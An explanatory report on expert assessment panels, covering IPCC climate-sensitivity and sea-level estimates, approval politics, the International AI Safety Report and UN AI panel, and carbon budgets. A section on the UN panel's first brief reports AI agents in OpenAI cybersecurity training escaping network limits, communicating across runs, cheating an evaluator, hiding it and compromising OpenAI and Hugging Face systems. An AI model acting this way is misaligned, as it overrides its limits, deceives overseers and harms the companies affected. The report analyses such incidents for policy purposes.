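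Sherwood, Webb and colleagues combined these lines of evidence in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020) and obtained a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C. If three independent estimates each have a standard error of 1 °C, their combination has an error of about 0.6 °C, so several weak pieces of evidence can be fairly strong together. The gain shrinks if the estimates share a hidden mistake. The sixth assessment took a similar approach and stopped relying directly on the spread of climate models, some of which now gave values above 5 °C. The dispute has narrowed but continues. The independent researcher Nicholas Lewis reworked the 2020 calculation with different data and statistical choices and got a lower likely range of about 1.75 to 2.7 °C.

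The 2020 team that made this advance worked under the World Climate Research Programme, which is separate from the IPCC, and spent several years on this one question. The IPCC's periodic assessments recorded how much the evidence had improved and showed researchers where it was still weak.

Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and a goal of limiting warming to 2 °C in 2010, while the estimated range for climate sensitivity was wide. They adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, two years after the range widened again. They could reach these agreements because even the low end of the range implied substantial warming if emissions kept growing. None of the agreements required governments to agree on a single value, and under the Paris Agreement each country chooses its own target.

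The wide range of estimates for climate sensitivity probably made it harder to agree on how much to cut emissions. The political scientist Zuhad Hai (2025) points out in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* that a wide range for sensitivity implies a wide range of necessary cuts. Vulnerable countries can cite the high end, and large emitters can cite the uncertainty.

### Ice sheets and the missing tail

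The most serious failure of the assessments concerned sea level. The third assessment, in 2001, projected a rise of 9 to 88 cm by 2100. The fourth, in 2007, projected 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, which made the worst case look less severe, but this range excluded any future acceleration of glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica. Satellites had recently shown these glaciers speeding up, and the ice-sheet models of the time could not reproduce this.

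In the fourth assessment, the heading of the table stated that the range for sea-level rise excluded faster ice flow, and the text warned that larger rises were possible and that nobody knew enough to give an upper limit. A coastal planner who copied the range into a design document would still have used 59 cm as the worst case, although faster ice flow was the process most likely to raise the sea further. When the fifth assessment included it in 2013, the top of the likely range for 2100 was 98 cm.

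For *The rapid disintegration of projections*, O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) interviewed participants in the fourth assessment about how it came to give no projection for the West Antarctic ice sheet. They found that new observations had undermined the old consensus, and that the way the panel chose authors and divided them into chapter teams made it harder to form a new one, so it was easier to agree to omit a number than to settle on one.

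The same researchers, with Keynyn Brysse, then argued more broadly in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013) that scientists demand more evidence for a dramatic finding than for a mild one because they value restraint and fear looking alarmist. The researchers compared past projections with later observations and found that scientists had underestimated several changes, including sea-level rise. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues (2019) counted the uncertainty terms in IPCC reports and concluded that the panel's language itself makes its reporting conservative.

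The ice-sheet case supports the charge well, but the evidence for a general bias is weaker. The IPCC has made many projections, and critics are more likely to study the ones that turned out too low. Its projections of average temperature have been fairly accurate. The panel's rules may explain the ice-sheet omission without any fear of drama, because authors who lack confidence in their understanding of a process have no approved way to give its probability. Either way, planners are left without outcomes that may account for most of the expected loss, as the earlier example of fat tails showed.

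The panel has since changed its practice. In its guidance for the fifth assessment, it asked authors to quantify the tails of a distribution where possible. The sixth assessment describes "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes" separately from the likely range. Its likely range for sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions is 0.63 to 1.01 m. It adds that a rise approaching 2 m by 2100, and 5 m by 2150, "cannot be ruled out" because of deep uncertainty about the ice sheets.

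The IPCC's 2007 report gave cities no figure for an extreme rise in sea level, but a city can now test a flood barrier against a rise of 2 m. It still cannot work out how much to spend on the extra height, because the panel gives no probability for that outcome. The label "low-likelihood" may also reassure people too much. The panel applies it to outcomes whose probability is "low or not well known", and an outcome whose probability is not well known is not necessarily improbable.

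### What governments argue about

Governments argue over single words in the summary because others reuse its text. *Politics of approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes how the summary's sentences and figures pass into ministers' speeches, press coverage and treaty negotiations. During the sixth assessment, fossil-fuel producers got references to a phase-out of fossil fuels removed from the summary on cutting emissions. China had suggested "phase down of unabated coal power" instead, while Saudi Arabia and India wanted no such phrase. In 2023 the United Arab Emirates, which was presiding over that year's climate summit, claimed there was "no science" behind demands for a phase-out. Hai attributes this claim partly to the absence of those references.

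Hai studied disputes over draft wording using published summaries of the closed approval sessions for the fifth and sixth assessments. The data cover 574 statements and record which countries challenged or defended the draft. The main conflict was between older industrial powers, such as the United States, and newer ones, such as India, over whom the text would hold responsible. Countries' voting records at the UN General Assembly, which reflect their attitude to an American-led world order, explained 48% of the variation in their positions. Emissions explained 13%, though they should have predicted positions well if the main conflict had been between large polluters and the countries most exposed to warming.

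Countries on opposite sides of this divide clashed more over well-established findings than over uncertain ones. Hai's explanation is that large polluters share an interest in emphasising doubt, but argue about how to divide the burden when no doubt remains. The effect is small. For the United States and Saudi Arabia, which disagreed on 22 of the statements, moving from the most certain findings to the least certain would mean about two fewer disagreements. The evidence also comes from a period when most of the science was already firm. Still, the result counts against the hope that political conflict will ease once experts agree on the size of a risk.

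### Whether approval binds governments

The panel's defenders regard government approval as the source of its influence. Its former chair Rajendra Pachauri told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved the fourth assessment and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". A delegation that has accepted a sentence in an IPCC meeting will find it awkward to dispute the same sentence in treaty talks. Scientists working alone might write a bolder report, but any government could dismiss it as somebody else's opinion.

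A government that approves a summary makes a political commitment, which it can evade. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a special report on 1.5 °C of warming but had the minutes record that approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At that year's climate summit, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a text "welcoming" the report. But De Pryck notes that campaigners have used approved summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits, where a government's earlier consent can count against it.

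Approval therefore seems to make established findings harder to deny, but also to exclude some findings that governments dislike. This trade-off is reasonable as long as the authors keep control of the full chapters and people read them. Some researchers want the panel to feature the chapters and technical summaries more prominently, and to leave the most political questions to bodies outside government influence.

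The American government has recently gone beyond contesting the text of scientific assessments and published its own. In July 2025 the Department of Energy released a report by five researchers whom Chris Wright, the energy secretary, had chosen. John Christy, Judith Curry and their three co-authors accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argued that warming does less economic damage than commonly believed and that aggressive emission cuts might do more harm than good. The Environmental Protection Agency cited the report when it proposed to revoke its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health.

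The five authors had worked for about two months, without open nominations or public review of a draft. More than 85 scientists published a detailed rebuttal accusing the five of selective citation and errors. Several of the five had long argued in print that mainstream assessments exaggerate the danger. Their views would be a legitimate part of a wider assessment, but a panel drawn from one side of a dispute cannot show what the evidence as a whole supports.

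In January 2026, President Trump signed *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), a memorandum that covers 66 bodies and agreements. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate action* (2026) reports that these include the IPCC and the UN climate convention. For UN bodies, withdrawal means ending participation or funding. American scientists can still become IPCC authors, because observer organisations may nominate them. But a government that stays away from the approval session has not agreed to what the session approves, so the argument from ownership no longer applies to the United States.

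### The seventh assessment's timetable

Governments can also weaken an assessment by delaying it. The Paris Agreement provides for a "global stocktake" every five years, in which countries review their collective progress before setting new targets. The second ends at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries want all three working-group reports finished by then. According to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026), Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, arguing that more time would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of reviewing drafts and let more countries take part.

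These reasons have some substance. Bomzan (2026) wrote *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that opposes tying the reports to the stocktake. The panel chose its authors only in August 2025, less than three years before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. All four timetables that governments considered in October 2026 put the physical-science report in April or May 2028. The other two reports would appear between July and October 2028 in the fastest versions and in April and July 2029 in the slowest, so even the fastest timetable would deliver only one report before the technical phase ends.

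A later date would also suit governments that expect the findings to strengthen demands on them. Varadhan (2026) reported in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review timeline* that countries may have to decide on the next phase of climate action without consensus on issues such as how far some warming can be reversed.

At the October meeting in Addis Ababa, governments failed to agree on the timetable for the sixth meeting in a row. They also failed to agree on a budget, leaving the panel in a "serious funding crisis", according to Carbon Brief's *Why a pivotal IPCC meeting in Ethiopia ended in 'profound disappointment'* (2026). Because the panel works by consensus, a few governments can hold up a schedule that most others want.

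Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had warned that publishing all three reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. The reports on impacts and on cutting emissions will therefore probably miss the stocktake. Negotiators will still have annual updates such as the one by Forster and colleagues, which can be published without governments' permission but lack their approval.

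## Scientific assessment panels for AI

Since 2023, governments have set up two initiatives to assess AI for them. The International AI Safety Report grew out of Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Both partly answer the call for an "IPCC for AI". However, governments endorse each IPCC summary by approving it line by line, and they do not approve the text of either AI initiative.

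### Who writes the text

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | To give governments a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI | To assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI every year, outside the military |
| Authors | More than 30 writers, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | 40 members, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs |
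| Role of governments | Nominate advisers, who comment on a draft | Appoint the members |
| Final say | The writing team, with ultimate responsibility resting on the chair | The panel |
| Publications | First edition in January 2025, updates in October and November 2025, second edition in February 2026 | Preliminary report in July 2026, briefs in September and November 2026, full report due in 2027 |

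For the second edition of the safety report, Bengio and colleagues sent early drafts to subject specialists and then a full draft to the government nominees, senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers decided which comments to accept, so a government's nominee could object to a sentence but not remove it. As in an IPCC chapter team, some contributors had disagreed in print. Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, who led opposing papers on evidence-based AI policy, both belonged to the writing group. The second edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It omits some subjects that the first edition included, such as bias and copyright, partly because the UN panel has a broader remit.

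More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed 40 of them, with no more than two of any nationality. The General Assembly had created the panel by consensus, but it approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Guterres said the panel would let all countries "engage on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026). Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. UN staff support their work but do not direct it, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

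The two bodies share a chair, and UN panel members Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were also senior advisers to the 2026 safety report. Agreement between the two bodies is therefore not agreement between two independent groups.

### How the panels describe disagreement

The UN panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. Both bodies usually describe disagreements by writing that some experts believe one thing and others believe another.

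Bengio and colleagues use this form for loss of control, which they define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely difficult or impossible. They report that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others find them implausible, either because they think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dispute to differing expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them, which helps readers see what evidence might change an expert's mind. But the passage doesn't include probabilities, dates or the number of experts who hold each view, although some figures existed, including the two groups' estimates from the 2023 adversarial collaboration.

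*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) quotes the UN panel's brief on loss of control as reporting that some experts consider human marginalisation or extinction "plausible" while others dismiss such scenarios as "highly unlikely". Someone who puts the chance at 3% could accept both descriptions. The IPCC's likelihood scale defines "very unlikely" as a probability of at most 10%. Without such a scale, a government cannot tell whether the sceptics mean 5% or 0.1%, and the difference could decide whether a costly precaution is worthwhile.

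The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) states that no reliable estimate of the likelihood of loss of control exists, but it does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This caution is sensible, but it gives planners even less to work with than the IPCC's warning about an extreme rise in sea level, which at least includes a height.

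The brief also defines loss of control more broadly than the safety report does. Its definition covers situations in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. A temporary failure could meet this definition, whereas the safety report's definition requires that control be almost impossible to recover. One expert could therefore give very different probabilities for the two definitions without being inconsistent.

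Bengio and colleagues report that some economists predict modest effects on employment, while others argue that employment and wages will fall significantly if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks. An economist who doubts that AI will become that capable could agree with both predictions, since the second is conditional. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that assumptions about AI's abilities explain part of the dispute. They give numerical ranges for effects that researchers have already measured, such as productivity gains of 15–30% in most workplace experiments, but not for the future effects that economists dispute.

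In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) treats the conflict in the evidence on jobs as a finding in itself. It contrasts a relative fall of about 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI with Danish data that show almost no effect, and concludes that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. But the American figure covers only young workers in exposed occupations, and Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from both countries that found no link between AI and overall employment. The contrast may therefore be due more to which workers the researchers studied than to national institutions.

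### What calibrated language would add

The IPCC's scales would have required authors to grade the evidence and the level of agreement behind each important claim. They would probably not have produced a probability of extinction, since the IPCC's guidance discourages numbers for poorly understood processes. Bengio and colleagues give such grades only for broad groups of risks. For example, they describe the evidence on harms from AI-generated media as robust, and note that the evidence on some future risks comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

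The UN panel's preliminary report states that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions. These claims are hard to interpret because both could be true whether the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000 or one in two. A disclaimer states that the report represents a broad consensus and that members need not endorse every point, but it does not identify the points on which they differed.

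Calibrated terms also let readers compare one edition with the next, as they can with the IPCC's successive ranges for climate sensitivity. If a future AI assessment again reports that some experts find loss of control plausible and others do not, readers will not be able to tell from the wording whether the experts have moved closer to agreement.

### Two explanations of one incident

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. The brief describes how AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests between May and July bypassed network restrictions and communicated across runs that should have stayed separate, with no person directing the individual steps. The agents also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems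 of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

Tucker and colleagues object that the panel concentrated on the second lesson and so treated corporate misconduct as a technical puzzle. In their view, the system did what its builders set it up to do. The agents had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and few enforced rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. Tucker and colleagues want governments to rely on corporate liability, which does not require settling the argument about catastrophe.

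A court can make a company pay for a break-in without deciding how likely extinction is. But as the panel pointed out, some losses may be too large for one company to cover, so liability is of limited use in the worst cases. A ruling on liability also wouldn't settle whether people will be able to control more capable agents. A better test environment should solve the problem if a badly built one was the only cause, but if training also made the agents inclined to evade limits, later agents may find ways around the better environment too. The evidence from this one incident fits both explanations, and the panel does not report how much weight its members give to each.

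The choice of words can favour one side. The panel says it uses terms such as "goal" and "cheat" only as shorthand for observable behaviour. Tucker and colleagues found passages that go further, such as one where agents "willingly" risked losing their reward for the benefit of the group. Readers who see AI as a tool will find that description misleading, though those who see advanced AI as an agent may find it apt.

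Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes a related complaint about the preliminary report. The report's definition of AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" omits the people who build them, yet the panel later identifies design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm. Forty experts accepted the definition, but that does not make it neutral.

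### Legitimacy and independence

In 2024, writers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued that government involvement gives a scientific assessment its legitimacy. Others put more value on independence and speed. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) acknowledged both concerns in the subtitle of *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, "Balancing Rigor and Legitimacy". The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for 134 developing countries, calls the balance fragile. Governments need assessments that account for political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones.

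Governments help choose the UN panel's members but do not approve its findings. A government that voted for the members will find it awkward to dismiss them as outsiders, but it can still dispute anything they write. Doing without government approval makes the panel faster. It released its preliminary report less than four months after its first meeting, while the IPCC's governments are still arguing over the timetable for their next reports. Independence probably also made the text franker. The panel warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture". The United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading models, might well have objected to that warning in a line-by-line approval session.

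Broad membership also affects which subjects the panel covers. Its preliminary report cites a UN finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. Its second brief, in November 2026, addressed how to benefit from AI without building a frontier model, a concern for many of these countries. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's advice that countries can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or develop narrower ones, and so "sidestep many AI risks". This may reduce the risks from a country's own use of frontier models, but it gives little protection against a cyberattack launched with someone else's model. The panel's first brief noted that AI failures can cross national borders.

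A 2025 paper proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, build scientific consensus itself, without governments. The conference already brings researchers together every year, and they know much of the evidence first-hand. But many of them work for the companies being assessed, and few are experts on employment or biological weapons. Governments would also have no particular reason to accept the result.

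Participants in a 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling found an IPCC-like structure attractive but warned that it would create pressure towards conservative estimates. Excluding governments from the drafting might not remove that pressure. A panel of 40 people with very different backgrounds may find it easier to give no estimate than to agree on one, as the IPCC scientists did when they left out the West Antarctic ice sheet in 2007. The panel could instead publish each member's estimate for a defined harm by a defined date, which would show the disagreement without requiring members to resolve it.

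### Annual reports on a fast-moving technology

Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025 for their February 2026 edition. If the next edition appears a year later, even the newest evidence in the old one will be more than 14 months old by then. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will grow four- to elevenfold in those 14 months.

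Some of the findings became outdated even sooner. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had seen the behaviours needed for loss of control only in rudimentary forms and in laboratory settings, where the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. By July, OpenAI's agents had compromised the systems of two companies. People stopped the agents, so the incident does not refute the February edition's separate statement that current systems could not cause an irreversible loss of control. But an official who relied on that edition in the summer would have thought such behaviour was confined to experiments.

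Other findings, such as why tests before release predict real-world behaviour poorly, stay useful for longer. These suit an annual report, while events are better covered in shorter briefs. The UN panel's brief on the OpenAI incident appeared within two months of the end of the period it covered. The panel released it unedited and plans to post updates on the same page, listing the earlier versions so readers can see what has changed.

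Panels that publish faster still depend on developers for information. The UN panel writes that companies largely design their own models' safety tests, and that government experts mainly receive the results developers choose to share. For its first brief, the panel had disclosures from OpenAI and Hugging Face, as well as an independent investigation by METR. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside many references from AI companies, which alerts readers to possible bias but does not correct it.

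Greater openness would help only if companies also reported in a form that others could check. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not usually make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could confirm or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. The UN panel could list the figures it wants every developer to report in the same form, and record which companies decline.

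The panel has no regulatory powers, so it would need governments to make such reporting compulsory. The United States is in the best position to do so, since it has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. But it voted against the panel's membership, and the 2026 safety report lists China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated advisers.

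## Carbon budgets

Neither AI panel has given governments a quantity to limit. Climate scientists have, even though their estimates of how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide still span a wide range. Their quantity is the remaining carbon budget, which converts that response into a number of tonnes. Britain has also written carbon budgets into law, but these have little in common with the scientific ones except the name.

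### From degrees to tonnes

In 2009 several research teams reported that the warming caused by carbon dioxide is nearly proportional to the total amount people have emitted. A tonne emitted in 1960 and a tonne emitted in 2020 therefore add about the same to long-term warming. As carbon dioxide builds up, each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but the oceans and forests also absorb a smaller share of emissions, so more stays in the air. These two effects roughly cancel out.

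The slope of this line, called the transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE), is the warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The best estimate is 0.45 °C. *Assessing the size and uncertainty of remaining carbon budgets* (Lamboll, Nicholls and colleagues, 2023) uses a range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C, the top of which is more than twice the bottom. TCRE depends on both how much carbon stays in the air and how strongly the climate reacts to it, so much of the dispute over climate sensitivity also applies to TCRE. But people who disagree about the slope can still agree that a limit on temperature implies a limit on total emissions, and that carbon dioxide will keep adding to warming until net emissions reach zero.

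The formula for the remaining budget *B* is

*B* = (*L* − *W* − *N* − *Z*) / TCRE − *F* − *R*.

The part in brackets is the warming that future carbon dioxide can still cause. Dividing it by TCRE converts degrees into tonnes. The table gives the values from the 2026 edition of the annual climate indicators.

| Term | Meaning | Value for a 1.5 °C limit |
|---|---|---|
| *L* | Chosen temperature limit | 1.5 °C |
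| *W* | Human-caused warming so far (average for 2016–2025) | 1.24 °C |
| *N* | Further warming from other gases and from particles | 0.10 °C |
| *Z* | Warming still to come from carbon dioxide after emissions stop | 0 °C |
| *F* | Effect of thawing permafrost and other feedbacks that TCRE leaves out | 7 billion tonnes |
| *R* | Emissions since the middle of the 2016–2025 period | 213 billion tonnes |

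The best estimate of *Z* is zero because two slow processes offset each other. After emissions stop, the oceans keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which cools the planet, but the surface also keeps warming in response to the heat already trapped. The formula includes *R* because a ten-year average describes the climate at the middle of the decade, and people have emitted another five years of carbon dioxide since then.

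For 1.5 °C, the remaining warming is 1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 = 0.16 °C. Dividing by 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes gives about 360 billion tonnes, and subtracting the 220 billion in the last two rows leaves about 140 billion. Forster and colleagues estimate 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, for a 50% chance of staying below the limit. The difference comes from rounded inputs. An error of 0.01 °C in the estimate of warming so far changes the budget by about 22 billion tonnes, roughly half a year of emissions.

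At the 2025 rate of 42 billion tonnes a year, a budget of 130 billion tonnes would last a little more than three years. Other gases and particles also affect temperatures, so they might not cross 1.5 °C exactly when the budget runs out. Human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27 °C a decade, which would bring it to 1.5 °C around 2030.

Forster and colleagues follow the methods of the IPCC's sixth assessment, changing them only where data or models have improved. They also publish the code for the budget, so anyone who doubts the estimate of 130 billion tonnes can change one input and see the effect.

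### What a 50% chance leaves out

A government that wants a better than even chance of staying below the limit has to allow for a higher TCRE. At 0.63 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, the same formula gives about 34 billion tonnes, close to the published budget of 30 billion for an 83% chance. The table shows Forster and colleagues' budgets for three limits, in billions of tonnes from the start of 2026.

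| Chance of staying below the limit | 1.5 °C | 1.7 °C | 2 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 340 | 930 | 1,800 |
| 33% | 210 | 650 | 1,310 |
| 50% | 130 | 500 | 1,050 |
| 67% | 80 | 390 | 860 |
| 83% | 30 | 300 | 690 |

Scientists can report the whole range of TCRE and leave governments to decide how much risk of overshooting to accept. The Paris Agreement does not specify how likely it must be that warming stays within its temperature limits. According to Lamboll and colleagues, people generally read it as requiring a 50% chance of staying below 1.5 °C and a 66–90% chance of staying below 2 °C.

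The percentages include only the uncertainty in TCRE, not the uncertainty about how much warming will follow after emissions stop. Lamboll and colleagues estimate this warming at zero, give or take 0.19 °C. At the central TCRE, 0.19 °C is equivalent to about 420 billion tonnes. Errors in either direction are equally likely, so including this uncertainty changes the 50% budget much less than the more cautious budgets. In an alternative calculation that includes it and averages two simple climate models, the 67% budget for 1.5 °C falls from 80 billion tonnes to zero, and the 83% budget from 30 billion to minus 220 billion.

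A negative budget means that past emissions have committed the world to exceeding the limit. To return below it, people would have to remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit. A minister who reads the 83% row as an 83% chance of success is therefore too optimistic.

Gases other than carbon dioxide add another large uncertainty. The published budgets assume that between 2020 and 2050 the world cuts methane by about half, nitrous oxide by about a fifth and sulphur dioxide by about four-fifths. Methane and nitrous oxide warm the planet, while sulphur dioxide forms particles that cool it by reflecting sunlight. Depending on how far these emissions fall, the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower, a swing larger than the whole budget for 1.5 °C.

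Much of this uncertainty concerns what farmers, companies and governments will do, so better temperature measurements would not remove it. When Lamboll and colleagues calculated the 1.5 °C budget separately for different economic models and storylines about future society, they got results ranging from 80 to 490 billion tonnes. The budget therefore depends partly on scenarios, and there are no agreed probabilities for the storylines behind them.

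### Why the budget fell by 370 billion tonnes

In its sixth assessment, the IPCC estimated that people could emit 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020 and still have an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. The estimate of this budget from the start of 2026 is 130 billion tonnes. Emissions between those dates account for about 250 billion tonnes of the drop, and revisions to the science behind the estimate account for the other 120 billion or so.

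The largest revision, a cut of around 100 billion tonnes, concerns cooling particles. Burning coal and oil produces these particles along with carbon dioxide, so they decline as countries give up fossil fuels, exposing warming they had masked. Updated models give the particles a stronger cooling effect, which means more warming as the air gets cleaner and a smaller carbon budget. Lamboll and colleagues traced much of this change to an update of a single climate model. The update corrected the record of past particle emissions and was equivalent to only about 0.05 °C. A newer set of scenarios cut the budget by about 10 billion tonnes more, and a slightly higher estimate of the warming so far cut it by a few tens of billions.

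Governments allowed 250 billion of the fall to happen, and that part would have been the same if the science had not changed. The rest came from revisions, which show that the original 500 billion was probably too large. A country that had planned its emissions around a fixed share of the 500 billion would have emitted too much even if it had kept to its plan.

Revisions can also add to the budget. The 2025 edition of the indicators gave 130 billion tonnes, and the figure was the same a year later, although the world had emitted about 42 billion tonnes in between. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) explains that estimated human-caused warming had risen less than expected, which largely offset the year's emissions. The unchanged figure could easily mislead readers into thinking that a year of high emissions had done no harm.

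Other teams get different results for the same date. The Global Carbon Project, an international research group that tracks emissions, estimates the budgets from January 2026 at 170 billion tonnes for 1.5 °C and 1,055 billion for 2 °C. Its figure for 2 °C is within 1% of the one in the table, but its figure for 1.5 °C is about 30% higher. When little of a budget is left, a small disagreement about temperature makes a large proportional difference to the estimate of what remains, so the 1.5 °C budget is a less useful guide now than when it was ten times the size.

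According to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), fossil-fuel emissions will fall by 0.4% this year, but total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from clearing land, will be about 43.3 billion tonnes. Subtracting that total from the remaining carbon budget leaves less than 90 billion tonnes at the start of 2027 for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. The 30 billion tonnes for an 83% chance have already been emitted.

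### Sharing out the total

Once scientists have a global total, countries can disagree about how to divide it. Dividing 130 billion tonnes equally would give each person alive about 16 tonnes in total. Poorer countries can argue that rich ones used up most of the original budget and should get less of what remains. Rich countries prefer to start from current emissions, which favours those that already emit a lot. Physics cannot settle this dispute, but any increase in one country's share means a smaller share for the rest or a higher temperature for all.

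Governments have never agreed on how to divide the global carbon budget among countries. They choose their own targets under the Paris Agreement, so the targets need not add up to any particular budget. A national government that wants a binding limit has to create one itself.

### Five-year caps in British law

The House of Commons passed Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 by 463 votes to five. The Act set a long-term emissions target for 2050 and required the government to set five-year caps on emissions, also called carbon budgets, for the years before then. In 2019 a Conservative government raised the 2050 target from an 80% cut in emissions, compared with 1990, to a 100% cut, or "net zero".

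| | Remaining carbon budget | British carbon budget |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Carbon dioxide from the whole world | All main greenhouse gases from the United Kingdom |
| Period | From now until net emissions reach zero | Five years |
| Basis | A temperature limit and a chosen likelihood | A path to the 2050 target, taking account of science, technology and cost |
| Changes | Whenever scientists update the estimate | Only when ministers and Parliament amend it |
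| Legal force | None | Binding on the government |

The government must set each cap about 12 years before its period begins, which gives companies time to plan power stations, factories and car models. Ministers first take advice from the Climate Change Committee, an independent body that the Act created. They may reject the advice if they explain why, but Carbon Brief notes that no government has rejected it when setting a budget. Both houses of Parliament then vote on the budget, and the government must publish a plan for meeting it.

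The Act also makes a budget hard to loosen. Once the deadline for setting it has passed, ministers can alter it only if the circumstances on which they based it have changed significantly. They must also ask the committee for advice again and get Parliament's approval. They cannot change a budget after its period has ended, so a government that has missed one cannot rewrite it.

The seventh budget allows 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent between 2038 and 2042, or 107 million a year. Britain emitted about 407 million tonnes in 2025. The budget would put emissions 87% below their 1990 level by 2040, and Parliament had passed it into law by 24 June 2026, according to the Climate Change Committee's *Carbon budgets, targets and progress*.

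The cap in the seventh budget follows from the 2050 target and from judgements about how quickly the country can change. It cannot be Britain's share of the global budget for an even chance of 1.5 °C, because at current rates the world will have used up that budget by about 2029, nine years before the British period starts. The government also considered cuts of 83% and 89%. It thought 83% might discourage investment and 89% might prove undeliverable, which would damage the country's credibility. The campaign group Carbon Reckoning argues that even an 87% cut fails to meet Britain's international obligations, and is raising money to challenge the government in court.

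The legal budget did not require agreement on cost either. Ministers adopted the cap that the committee had recommended, although the government estimated the net investment needed at about 1.2% of national income a year and the committee's equivalent figure was 0.2%. The government expects people to change their diets and flying habits less than the committee does, so it relies more on expensive machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. It also expects the price of clean technology to fall more slowly. In recent analysis, the government assumed that electric cars would never become cheaper to buy than petrol cars, whereas the committee expected them to match petrol cars on price within a few years. Carbon Brief reports that new electric cars in Britain are already cheaper on average.

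### Britain's record

Britain met its first three budgets, which covered 2008 to 2022, and the Climate Change Committee (2026) expects it to meet the fourth comfortably. Emissions in 2025 were 50% below their 1990 level. Britain did not achieve this simply by moving factories abroad, since emissions from making the goods it imports, which the budgets leave out, have been fairly flat since about 2008. Its total carbon footprint has therefore fallen by a similar amount.

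The record is still weaker evidence that the law works than it seems. Electricity supply accounts for almost half of the fall in emissions since 2008, mainly because Britain stopped burning coal, and nobody can observe how fast that would have happened without the Act. The fourth and fifth budgets were also set before the net-zero target. The committee warns that Britain must emit less than both allow to stay on course for later budgets, so a government could comply with the law and still be off course.

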